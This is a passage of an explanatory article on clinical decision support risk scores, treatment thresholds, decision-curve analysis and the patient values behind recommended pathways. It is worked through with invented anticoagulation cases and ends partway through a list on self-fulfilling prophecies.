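# Risk Scores in Clinical Decision Support: Designing Systems That Let Clinicians Choose a Different Treatment

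## What are a risk score and a recommended treatment pathway?

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, estimates or recommendations when they make a decision. Hospitals and general practices use these systems to catch dangerous drug combinations, remind staff of overdue tests, suggest diagnoses and estimate what is likely to happen to a patient. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) divides a CDSS into a set of rules or a statistical model with the data it needs, an engine that applies the rules or model to the patient's record, and a display that shows the clinician the result.

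Many clinical decision support systems produce a risk score, which estimates how likely a patient is to have a condition or suffer an event. The score may be a probability, a points total or a category. Many systems also recommend a treatment pathway, which is a set sequence of tests, treatments or referrals for patients who meet stated conditions. Clinicians often see the score and pathway on the same screen, which makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that the pathway follows from the score. Choosing a drug for a patient takes information that the risk score does not contain, and a clinician who has that information may have good reason to choose a different treatment.

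### From the "Greek Oracle" to the order screen

Doctors have worried about programs that give them answers for about as long as such programs have existed. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems*, a survey, dates one early example, AAPhelp, to 1971. This Leeds University program attempted to automate the diagnosis of acute abdominal pain. In the same decade, a group at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1, which covered general internal medicine. Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that a single case took 60 to 90 minutes, because the physician had to translate the patient's findings into a vocabulary of 5,000 terms, type them in and watch the program work. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that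 the ambitions of this early design were part of the reason diagnostic programs had not been widely adopted. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the doctor supplies the facts and receives a diagnosis. Miller objected on practical grounds, since few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case gets difficult. The successor program, Quick Medical Reference, was a toolkit. In seconds or minutes, a clinician could look up the findings of a disease, or enter their own diagnosis and see which of the patient's findings it explained and which expected findings were absent. In the lecture *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, Miller (2002) describes the clinician as the system's "pilot" and argues that researchers should evaluate the clinician and the program together, never the program alone.

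Decision support then moved into the software where doctors keep records and write orders. The lecture cites evidence for this approach from a 1976 crossover experiment, in which nine physicians responded to 51% of 327 clinical events when a computer made suggestions and to 22% of 385 events when it made none. By 2002 the order-entry system at Vanderbilt University's hospital, which put clinical pathways on the ordering screen, covered 625 of 650 beds and received over 12,000 orders a day. Interest grew further after *To Err Is Human*, a report that estimated that preventable medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in the United States. Governments responded by promoting guidelines and software to deliver them, and Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020) note in *What does it mean to provide decision support* that the resulting systems partly brought back the oracle. Machine learning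 added scores that software computes in the background, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts clinicians based on a single number. Users of INTERNIST-1 had to seek out the program and spend an hour with it, whereas the answer now often appears without a request, next to the button for ordering the drug.

### From patient data to an order

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman has high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Her doctor's software estimates her risk of stroke at 3% a year and recommends an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, which makes strokes less likely but bleeding more likely. She is afraid of bleeding because her sister nearly died of a stomach bleed while taking an anticoagulant. The software gets from her record to a prescription in seven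 steps.

1. **Data.** The software reads her age, sex, diagnoses and current drugs from the electronic record.
2. **Model.** A formula, which researchers fitted to the records of earlier patients, weighs these items.
3. **Probability.** The formula yields 3%: of 100 patients like her who take no anticoagulant, about three will have a stroke within a year.
4. **Category.** Cut-off points sort the figure into low, medium or high. Hers comes out as high.
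5. **Action threshold.** This is the level of risk at or above which the system recommends a given action. Her (invented) hospital has set it at 2% a year, so she is over it.
6. **Recommended pathway.** The screen now reads: start an anticoagulant, check kidney function, review in three months.
7. **Pre-filled order.** The prescription is already on the list of orders, complete with drug and dose, and the doctor has only to sign.

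The items on this list up to and including the probability describe the patient, and anyone who follows enough similar patients can check them by counting strokes. The category is less purely descriptive, because 3% is "high" only in comparison with something, and clinicians usually compare it with the level at which people get treated. From the action threshold on, the output concerns what the doctor should do. The pre-filled order also favors the anticoagulant by making it the default, the option that takes effect unless someone changes it.

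The predicted probability alone does not determine the threshold for treatment. Whoever sets the threshold also has to rely on beliefs about what the treatment achieves, how it burdens the patient and how much each of those matters. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad prognosis leads to more treatment in some clinical settings and less in others. Doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. In small cell lung cancer, doctors use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score to spare patients with a poor outlook a treatment they expect to be futile.

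The patient may not share those beliefs. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, compares decision support with a navigation app that picks a route by distance and time, even if the driver would prefer a scenic one. The woman with atrial fibrillation is in a similar position because hers is a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that the best option depends on how the patient weighs benefits against harms. Such decisions call for shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose together, using the evidence and the patient's preferences. If they choose something other than the anticoagulant, that is a departure, which means a clinician's choice of a treatment other than the one the system recommends.

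### Forms of output

A system can stop at the probability and leave the rest of the seven steps to the doctor. Output is descriptive if it states a risk or finding without naming an action, and prescriptive if it names one. The simplest descriptive output is a score alone, such as "stroke risk 3% a year". A coloured category, such as a red box labelled "high", also names no action, but a doctor who has learned that patients in the red category get anticoagulants will read it as an instruction.

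An interruptive alert opens over whatever the clinician is doing. *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care* distinguishes active alerts, which require the user to act, from passive ones, which do not. Even when an alert shows only a number, the interruption suggests that the clinician is expected to respond. The clinician can pass a soft stop, with or without giving a reason, while a hard stop blocks the order. Dismissing or reversing the software's output is called an override. An override is different from a departure from the pathway. A doctor can override a drug interaction alert and still prescribe what the pathway recommends, or depart from the pathway in a system that has no override button.

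Other systems present a list of options. For the invented patient, the list might include two anticoagulants, a device that closes off the part of the heart where most clots form, and no preventive treatment with a review in six months. A list leaves the choice open, though someone has decided which options to include and in what order. A single recommendation, such as "start an anticoagulant", leaves the least room for choice. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* describes a directive cardiovascular system that automatically recommended tests or treatments as clinicians entered orders. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led one to reject it. Sutton and colleagues list excessive trust among the harms of decision support and advise designers to avoid being too prescriptive. Experiments can test whether the form of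 the advice changes what clinicians choose.

Advice from a language model, software that generates text, is harder to classify as a risk score or a recommended pathway. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for kidney and pregnancy care that combines a chart of the patient's risk over time, a list of the factors behind it and a recommendation written by a language model. Clinicians consulted during its design had rejected static risk scores for lacking "narrative context". Other doctors put questions to a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with German trainee general practitioners, one of whom used language models to find diagnoses he or she had not thought of: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." One generated paragraph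 about the woman with atrial fibrillation could contain the 3%, the word "high", three options and a recommendation for one of them. A doctor can look up the action threshold in a hospital protocol, but the generated paragraph may go from risk to treatment with only a "therefore" and no stated threshold.

### Calibration and discrimination

Developers use measures of accuracy to defend their scores. One of the two most important is calibration, the agreement between estimated and observed risk. If a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 3% risk of stroke within the year and about 30 of them have one, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 15 do, its estimate was twice the observed risk.

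Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher estimates to patients who will have the event than to those who won't. The usual measure is the c-statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals the "area under the curve", or AUC. *Application of clinical prediction modeling in pediatric neurosurgery* defines it as the probability that a randomly selected patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly selected patient without it. Suppose a model estimates the stroke risk of five patients. The two who go on to have strokes had estimates of 8% and 3%, and the other three had estimates of 5%, 2% and 1%. There are six ways to pair a stroke patient with a stroke-free one. The stroke patient has the higher estimate in five of them, so the c-statistic is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

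If all five estimates were doubled, the order of the patients and the 0.83 would stay the same, but many more patients could cross a threshold for treatment. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, using a validation study of 2 million patients. The models had almost identical AUCs, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham would select 206 because it overestimated risk.

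Even if the stroke model has no such fault and the 3% is correct, that doesn't show that the woman should take the anticoagulant. Calibration and discrimination compare estimates with what happened to patients under whatever treatment they received. But a recommendation depends on the treatment effect, which is the difference a treatment makes to a patient's chance of an outcome.

The gap between the two can harm patients, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show with a hypothetical cancer centre. The centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model uses tumour growth because patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. With made-up numbers, suppose that 40 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months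 with radiotherapy and 20 without it, while 60 of 100 with slow-growing tumours survive either way. When everybody gets radiotherapy, the model's c-statistic is 0.60. When the centre withdraws radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, 20 more patients die within six months, and the c-statistic rises to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the groups has grown. Anyone who monitors the model by its discrimination will conclude that it has improved.

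Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a risk score is useful for treatment decisions either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simplified setting in which doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it is useless for decisions, because it hasn't changed what happens to patients. Suppose 3% is the risk of stroke without an anticoagulant. If the system leads doctors to prescribe an effective one to untreated patients, fewer than 3% of them will have strokes, and the estimate will start to look too high. Real clinics treat some patients and not others, so the proof doesn't fully apply to them, but a fall in accuracy after launch can still be good news. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, even a perfectly accurate 3% doesn't show how much the drug would lower her stroke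 risk, how likely it is to make her bleed, or whether she would rather risk a stroke or a bleed.

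## Why can two patients with the same score need different treatments?

The woman with atrial fibrillation has a 3% yearly risk of stroke, and her hospital's software recommends an anticoagulant because her risk exceeds its 2% action threshold. Suppose the next patient is a man with the same diagnosis and the same risk. His father lost his speech to a stroke and lived another nine years, and the man fears that far more than a bleed. The software recommends the drug to him too. Whether both should take it depends on what the threshold should be for each of them. One way to calculate that is decision analysis, which separates the chance of an outcome from how good or bad the outcome is.

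### The probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how likely a disease has to be before a doctor should treat it, when the doctor can't be certain of the diagnosis and has no further tests to order. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's model. It has four possible results, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't, and the doctor either treats or doesn't. Each result has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. The net benefit of treating the sick, B, is the utility of a treated patient with the disease minus that of an untreated one. The harm of treating the well, H, is the utility a patient without the disease loses by being treated.

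If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, treatment brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. Treatment is the better choice when the gain is larger:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (B + H) > H, and dividing by B + H gives the threshold:

p > H / (B + H)

A hypothetical patient may have a bacterial infection. If curing it does nine times as much good as a needless course of antibiotics does harm, the benefit B is 9, the harm H is 1, and the treatment threshold, H/(B + H), is 1/10, or 10%. A second patient has reacted badly to antibiotics before, so H is 3 and the threshold is 3/12, or 25%. If both have a 15% probability of infection, the doctor should treat the first patient and hold off on treating the second.

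*The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, a later paper by Pauker and Kassirer (1980), added diagnostic tests and replaced the single threshold with two. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worth its risks only when the probability falls between the two.

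### The threshold for a preventive drug

Nobody doubts that the woman has atrial fibrillation. Her 3% is the chance of a future stroke, and the drug's harm can fall on anyone who takes it, including the people it saves from a stroke. The formula still works if "sick" means "would have a stroke this year without the drug". It then needs three quantities:

- h, the number of extra bleeds the drug causes per patient per year
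- w, how bad a bleed is relative to a stroke
- r, the share of strokes the drug prevents

With everything measured in strokes, a patient who would otherwise have had a stroke gains r from the drug and loses h × w through the risk of bleeding, so B = r − h × w. A patient who would not have had a stroke only loses, so H = h × w. In the sum B + H the bleeding terms cancel and leave r. The threshold is therefore:

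risk > h × w / r

This assumes that both kinds of patient are equally likely to bleed. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive the same formula in another way and show how easy it is to get wrong. Their example is a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in people who had already had a clot in a vein. Over 6 to 12 months, 7.1% of the placebo group had another clot, against 1.3% of those on the drug, so r was about 0.81. They use 4.8% for the added risk of bleeding. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9%. The mistake is to count the next clot both as the disease to diagnose and as the harm that the disease does. This leads to dividing by the 7.1% as well, which gives a threshold of 83%, a probability that hardly any doctor would wait for before treating.

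In the running case, we assume the drug causes one extra major bleed per 100 patients a year (h = 1%) and prevents 60% of strokes (r = 0.6). Both figures are invented. Among 100 patients with a 3% yearly risk of stroke, the drug prevents 1.8 strokes and causes one major bleed each year. The man thinks a bleed is a third as bad as a stroke, and the woman thinks it is twice as bad.

| Weight of a bleed relative to a stroke (w) | Threshold (h × w / r) | Yearly result of treating 100 patients at 3% risk, counted in strokes |
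|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (the man) | 0.56% | gain of 1.47 |
| 1.2 (implied by the hospital's 2%) | 2% | gain of 0.6 |
| 1.8 (break-even) | 3% | no difference |
| 2 (the woman) | 3.3% | loss of 0.2 |

His risk is more than five times his threshold, so he should take the drug. Her risk is just below her threshold, so she is better off without it, given how bad she considers a bleed compared with a stroke. The hospital's 2% threshold also implies a weight, even if no one on the committee chose one. At these values of h and r, 2% is right only for people who think a bleed is 1.2 times as bad as a stroke.

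Withholding the drug from the man would be a mistake about seven times as large, measured on his scale, as giving it to the woman would be, measured on hers. When a patient's score is close to the threshold, neither choice is much worse than the other.

### How much do real patients' weights vary?

The average patient with atrial fibrillation seems closer to the man than to the woman. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* reports a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments with different risks. The 152 patients gave a disabling stroke 2.6 times the importance of a major bleed outside the skull, which makes w about 0.38. The 164 physicians had different preferences, so a doctor who sets the threshold by their own preferences may well get it wrong. *Patients' Perceptions of Atrial Fibrillation,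 Stroke Risk, and Oral Anticoagulation Treatment* describes a Canadian study in which patients rated a minor stroke as slightly worse than a major bleed, a moderate stroke as about equal to death, and a major stroke as worse than death. Using a single w is therefore a simplification, because its value depends on which kind of stroke and bleed the patient has in mind.

Patients differ widely in how they weigh bleeds against clots. In the research on vein clots that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, most patients thought a bleed was about three quarters as bad as a clot, but some would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, and others would accept none. Even excluding patients who would accept no extra bleeding, the treatment threshold for rivaroxaban ranges from 0.3% to 5.9%. A patient with a 3% risk of another clot could therefore be at ten times their threshold or about half of it, depending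 on their preferences.

Such numbers are rough. In the Japanese experiment, patients gave a disabling stroke 16 times the importance of a bleed that needs medical attention but isn't major. If importance translates directly into acceptable risk, they would accept a 16% increase in the risk of such bleeds for a 1% reduction in the risk of disabling stroke. *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* cites a study in which Japanese patients would accept only 2.2%, about a seventh as much, while American patients would accept 6.3%. These figures are enough to show that no single weight fits everyone, but they are much too imprecise to set a threshold to a decimal place.

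### Decision-curve analysis

Decision-curve analysis makes this trade-off explicit. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 because the usual measures of accuracy didn't show whether anyone would be better off using a model. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of men who have a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer. The doctor must decide which of them should have a biopsy, an invasive and painful procedure that can cause sepsis. A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a risk threshold of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so this doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

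The method uses those odds as an exchange rate between the two kinds of error:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × odds at the threshold

In the guide's hypothetical study, 10% of men have an aggressive cancer (the prevalence). One of the tests flags 40% of the men who have one (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the men who don't (its specificity). Of 1,000 men, 100 have an aggressive cancer, and the test finds 40 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 men without one. At a threshold of 10%, nine unnecessary biopsies offset the benefit of finding one cancer, so the 90 offset 10, and the net benefit is 40 − 10 = 30 per 1,000 men. This is equivalent to finding 30 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies.

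A decision curve repeats the calculation across a range of thresholds and compares using the test with biopsying everyone or no one. Three thresholds are enough to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Unneeded biopsies as bad as one missed cancer | Net benefit of the test, per 1,000 men | Net benefit of a biopsy for everyone | Net benefit of a biopsy for no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 35.3 | 52.6 | 0 |
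| 10% | 9 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 17.5 | −125 | 0 |

The test and the men are the same in every row. A man with young children who dreads a missed cancer and sets his threshold at 5% does better to skip the test and have the biopsy. At 10% or 20%, he should rely on the test. Hoessly (2026) explains this simply in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*. A test is better than treating no one if the disease rate among the people it flags is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone if the rate among the people it clears is below the threshold. Here, 40 of the 130 flagged men have cancer (31%), as do 60 of the 870 cleared men (6.9%). A man whose threshold is below 6.9% should therefore have a biopsy even if the test clears him.

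Choosing a threshold probability therefore means choosing how much of one harm to accept to avoid another. The hospital's 2% threshold for stroke has odds of 1 to 49, so the hospital accepts giving the drug to 49 people who would not have had a stroke in order to treat one who would. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) states that this rule requires a well-calibrated score. If patients scored at 2% really have a 1% risk, the hospital treats 99 people who would not have had a stroke for each one who would, instead of the 49 it agreed to.

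Even choosing the range of thresholds on the graph takes judgement. Vickers and colleagues stop at 20%, because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a prostate biopsy. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which concerns screening for opioid misuse, uses 5% to 50%. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* calculates net benefit up to 95%, where one needless invasive heart scan would be as bad as 19 missed referrals. Cardiologists are unlikely to hold that view. A claim that a model "improves decisions" holds for people whose thresholds lie in a certain range, so readers have to check whether that range is sensible. Vickers and colleagues also warn that decision curves are for research, not for use in consultations with patients. A curve can show a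 hospital at which thresholds a score is useful, but someone still has to find out the woman's threshold.

### McDougall and Birch on the patient's values

In *Computer knows best?*, the ethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019) warned that software could settle this trade-off on its own, replacing "doctor knows best" with "computer knows best". Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which read a cancer patient's record and sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (for consideration) and red (not recommended), ranked by disease-free survival. A patient who would give up some months of life to avoid months of vomiting got the same ranking as one who wanted every possible month. McDougall objected that the values behind the ranking did not come from the patient, and that nothing about a ranked list encouraged doctor or patient to notice that values were involved.

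McDougall wanted "value-flexible" systems, which base the ranking on the patient's own goals from the start. She rejected the alternative of bringing in the patient's wishes when doctor and patient discuss the list afterwards, because by then the patient is reacting to a ranking based on somebody else's priorities. She thought value-flexible systems might even improve on current practice, since many doctors don't ask about goals and a program could prompt them to.

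In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci (2019) replied that McDougall had confused artificial intelligence with machine learning, overlooked how large datasets could make treatment more personal, and failed to distinguish advice from decision-making. The last point matters most here, because the doctor and patient remain free to choose if Watson only advises. But Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) concede in *Ethics of medical AI* that the line is blurry, because Watson supports the decision partly by producing its own list of answers. Clinicians can give such a list very little weight or let it determine the decision almost completely.

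The same chapter describes tests of Watson. In an Indian study, its advice agreed with that of local oncologists in 96.4% of lung cancer cases and 81.0% of colon cancer cases. The study counted a case as agreement if the oncologists' choice was in Watson's green or amber group. In a Thai study, overall agreement was 83%, and some of the disagreement arose because local doctors preferred guidelines from outside the United States. These figures don't address McDougall's worry, because Watson's recommendation can match the experts' choice even when the patient, knowing the facts, wouldn't want that treatment.

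In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) applied McDougall's 2019 argument to decision thresholds. Many diagnostic programs calculate a probability, for example that a mammogram shows cancer. The developer can hide that probability and have the program display "recall recommended" whenever it exceeds, say, 70%. A lower threshold leads to more false alarms and a higher one to more missed cancers. Weighing those errors against each other takes a value judgement, and Birch and colleagues argue that the programmer is not entitled to make it for every patient at once.

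Birch and colleagues compare six ways of organising breast screening and recommend two. In one, the clinician receives the probability and a profile of the patient's attitudes to risk, then makes the recommendation. In the other, the software adjusts the threshold to the profile, and the clinician accepts or overturns the result. They reject designs without a human reader, even if the software accounts for the patient's values, because the patient advocates they surveyed in the United States mostly wanted a human involved. They also object to giving a clinician the probability with no information about the patient, because the clinician may then apply their own values to the decision. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article on the commentary, reports a firmer preference for giving the doctor the probability and letting doctor and patient set the personal threshold.

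### Should the threshold move with the patient?

The formula implies adapting the threshold to each patient because w differs between people, but doctors may not be able to measure w. According to *Patients' Perceptions of Atrial Fibrillation, Stroke Risk, and Oral Anticoagulation Treatment*, patients generally know little about atrial fibrillation and stroke prevention, and how they hear about the options can affect what they choose. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a questionnaire can sway the answers and that some patients have no preference to report. *Limitations in Contemporary Pharmacological Stroke Prevention Therapies in Atrial Fibrillation* notes that fewer patients would take anticoagulants based on their preferences alone than guidelines recommend, and treats those preferences as something doctors might change through education. On this view, the woman's w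 of 2 is a reaction to her sister's bleed, and a system that adapts to it will leave her at risk of a stroke she would have very much wanted to avoid.

Part of this objection concerns h rather than w. If she believes that the drug makes ten patients in 100 bleed each year, she is wrong about a fact, and her doctor should correct her before asking what she wants. But she may know that the figure is one in 100 and still think a bleed twice as bad as a stroke, in which case the doctor has no factual error to correct. At her level of risk, the doctor only needs to know whether w is above or below 1.8, and a mistake near that line does little harm. Birch and colleagues want a sensible default threshold for patients who have no view or would rather not give one. A fixed threshold also relies on a value of w, which it assigns to every patient without asking. The case for adapting the threshold seems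 strong to the extent that doctors can have this conversation, and [tools that elicit preferences] exist to help them.

A hospital might instead keep one threshold, disclose the values behind it and let the clinician adjust. This costs less and leaves the hospital only one rule to audit. The most developed proposal for disclosure is a label for clinical AI. The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* announced it in connection with *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026), a paper led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School. In the paper's hypothetical example, a 60-year-old man has back pain. A system shaped by a fee-for-service hospital recommends a scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation, and neither screen would show whose interests had decided it. Under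 the proposal, testers would run each system through a library of cases in which values conflict, and the label would show whether the system's choices resemble those of patients, clinicians or insurers.

Such labels matter most for language models, which have no written threshold to inspect. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 about growth hormone for a short but healthy 14-year-old boy, telling it to answer from the perspective of his doctor, his insurer or his parents. A user can steer the same model towards any of these viewpoints. In Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, Kohane attributes much of the problem to the stage of development when human feedback teaches a system whose perspective to put first.

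Disclosure may change very little, however. A doctor with ten minutes per patient can read a label, agree with it and still sign the pre-filled order. McDougall's point about ranked lists also applies, since the doctor still considers the patient's wishes after seeing the recommendation. A label also describes a system's general leanings, which won't help a doctor decide about one drug for one woman. A system with an explicit threshold can do better by printing the weight: "This recommendation assumes that a major bleed is 1.2 times as bad as a stroke." The doctor can ask the woman whether she agrees, and her answer will show whether the recommendation fits her. This form of disclosure is a reasonable second best where a hospital can't adapt the threshold, provided the doctor asks.

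Both arguments assume that the patient bears the consequences of the choice, but when a donor kidney goes to one person, someone else on the waiting list doesn't get it. If the eligibility threshold moved with each patient's preferences, patients who said they wanted a transplant more would move ahead of others who were just as ill, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. Yu and colleagues count it among the basic lessons of decision analysis that different parties' utilities are incompatible, so no formula can give each party the threshold it wants. A uniform threshold at least treats equally ill people alike.

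But applying the same threshold to everyone can be unfair if errors in the score fall on one group. Doctors use the eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, to determine who is eligible for a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended an equation that adjusted the estimate according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to improve accuracy, but it gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same blood result, and critics objected that this delayed their eligibility for transplants.

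Because the eGFR equation was public and shared, major hospitals could challenge it in 2020, and a national task force could recommend a replacement without race that balanced accuracy against equity. The same bias would have been harder to find and correct in thousands of private thresholds. A uniform rule for allocating scarce organs is defensible if it is open to that kind of challenge, but it needn't bind patients, who can still turn down a kidney they qualify for. Anticoagulants are not scarce in this way. If the woman declines hers, no other patient loses a place, so the hospital can't cite fairness between patients as a reason to hold her to its 2% threshold.

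## What does a risk score leave out?

The threshold calculations for the woman with atrial fibrillation assumed that an anticoagulant prevents 60% of strokes in everyone who takes it, so patients differed only in how they felt about bleeding. In practice, they also differ in how well a drug works for them, which a risk score doesn't include.

### High risk and high benefit

Suppose a third patient also has a 3% yearly risk of stroke, but most of it comes from narrowed arteries in his neck. An anticoagulant mainly prevents clots that form in the heart, so it lowers his stroke risk by only 20%. A fourth patient has the same artery disease and a 5% yearly risk. As before, the drug causes one extra major bleed per 100 patients a year, and the hospital counts a bleed as 1.2 strokes. All the figures are invented.

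| Patient | Yearly stroke risk without the drug | Share of strokes the drug prevents | Strokes prevented per 100 patients | Net result per 100, counted in strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 3% | 60% | 1.8 | gain of 0.6 |
| Third patient | 3% | 20% | 0.6 | loss of 0.6 |
| Fourth patient | 5% | 20% | 1.0 | loss of 0.2 |

Under the hospital's 2% threshold, all three patients get the drug. By the hospital's own weighting, only the woman benefits from it, and the patient with the highest risk is worse off.

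The number of strokes a treatment prevents per 100 patients is an absolute risk difference, which is the risk without the treatment minus the risk with it. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, call this the most clinically important measure of a treatment's effect. The statement is guidance from a panel of 16 experts on using clinical trials to predict how much a particular patient will benefit from a treatment.

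It also shows when a risk score is a good guide to benefit. If a drug prevents the same share of strokes in everybody, patients at higher risk gain more from it. In the panel's hypothetical example, a treatment cuts the odds of a bad outcome by a quarter but directly harms one patient in 100. Counting that harm, the treatment raises a 2% risk to about 2.5% and lowers a 20% risk to about 16.8%. At 4%, the benefit and the harm roughly cancel out. A trial whose patients had an average risk of 7% would show a benefit overall, even though the treatment harms those at the lowest risk.

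The pattern was similar in RITA-3, a trial that compared early invasive treatment with a more conservative approach in 1,810 patients with unstable angina or a related type of heart attack. When researchers divided the patients into quarters by predicted risk, the two lowest quarters got no benefit from early intervention. The eighth of patients at highest risk, who died or had a heart attack about eight times as often as the lowest quarter, benefited a great deal. A risk score would help a doctor choose here, because the trial showed how the benefit of early intervention changes with risk. The same score may not work for a different treatment. Doctors choose breast cancer patients for the drug trastuzumab by HER2 status, a biological feature of the tumour. *The Tip of the Iceberg* cites this as a model for selecting patients who are likely to respond.

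Some researchers want to estimate the benefit of treatment directly. In *The High-benefit Approach*, Inoue (2025) reviews his own group's reanalysis of SPRINT, a large trial of intensive blood pressure treatment. An ordinary prediction model sorts patients by their predicted outcome, but the group used a causal forest, an algorithm that sorts them by how much treatment appears to change that outcome. Treating the patients whom the algorithm expected to benefit reduced cardiovascular risk by 9.36 percentage points, compared with 1.65 points from treating everyone with a systolic pressure of 130 or more.

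There is reason to doubt a more than fivefold difference. Kent and colleagues warn that models used to search trial data for patients who respond to treatment often exaggerate the differences between patients. Such models can make some patients seem to benefit and others seem to be harmed even when the treatment does nothing. *Triglyceride-glucose index, CKM stage, and absolute benefit of intensive blood pressure control*, another reanalysis of SPRINT, found limited evidence that the relative effect of treatment varied with patients' metabolic health. It examined different characteristics, so it doesn't refute Inoue's result. Until other trials confirm such results, it is safer to multiply the patient's risk by the average relative effect from trials, adjusting for the few characteristics that are well known to change that effect.

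### Past treatment distorts the score

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home (recounted in Caruana et al., 2015). One model, made of readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have taken away the care that had kept them alive. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided not to use it because it could have learned the same pattern and nobody could inspect it to check.

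A stroke score can have a milder form of this problem. Suppose the records show that two thirds of patients like the woman were taking an anticoagulant. Those taking it had a 1.2% risk and those not taking it had a 3% risk, so the average was 1.8%. A formula that ignores treatment will estimate her risk at 1.8%, which is below the hospital's 2% threshold, so the software won't recommend the drug. The estimate is correct for a group in which two thirds of people take an anticoagulant, but her doctor needs to know her risk if she doesn't take one.

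A score meant to guide treatment therefore has to show the risk under each named option, over the same period. The woman might have a 3% risk of stroke and a 1% risk of a major bleed with no drug, compared with 1.2% and 2% on an anticoagulant. A device that closes off part of the heart would need its own pair of figures. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend building such models, called prediction-under-intervention models, when the aim is to improve treatment decisions.

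Such models are harder to build than ordinary risk scores because nobody can observe the drug's effect on the woman herself. She will either take it this year or not, so researchers have to compare similar people who did and didn't take it. A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, which makes the two groups comparable. When researchers use hospital records instead, doctors chose who got the drug, often for reasons they didn't write down, and this can bias the comparison. Kent and colleagues say it is not well understood when researchers can remove enough of this bias to trust the results.

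### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A score can also change the treatment that future patients receive, and then appear to be confirmed by what happens to them. The radiotherapy example in the first section was a case of what van Amsterdam and colleagues call a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. They describe another route to one, which starts with unequal care:

1. One group of patients has received worse care than others, so more of them have died.
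2. A model that learns from their records accurately predicts a poor outcome for the group.
3. Treatment is scarce, so clinicians reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome. The group goes without a treatment that would have helped.
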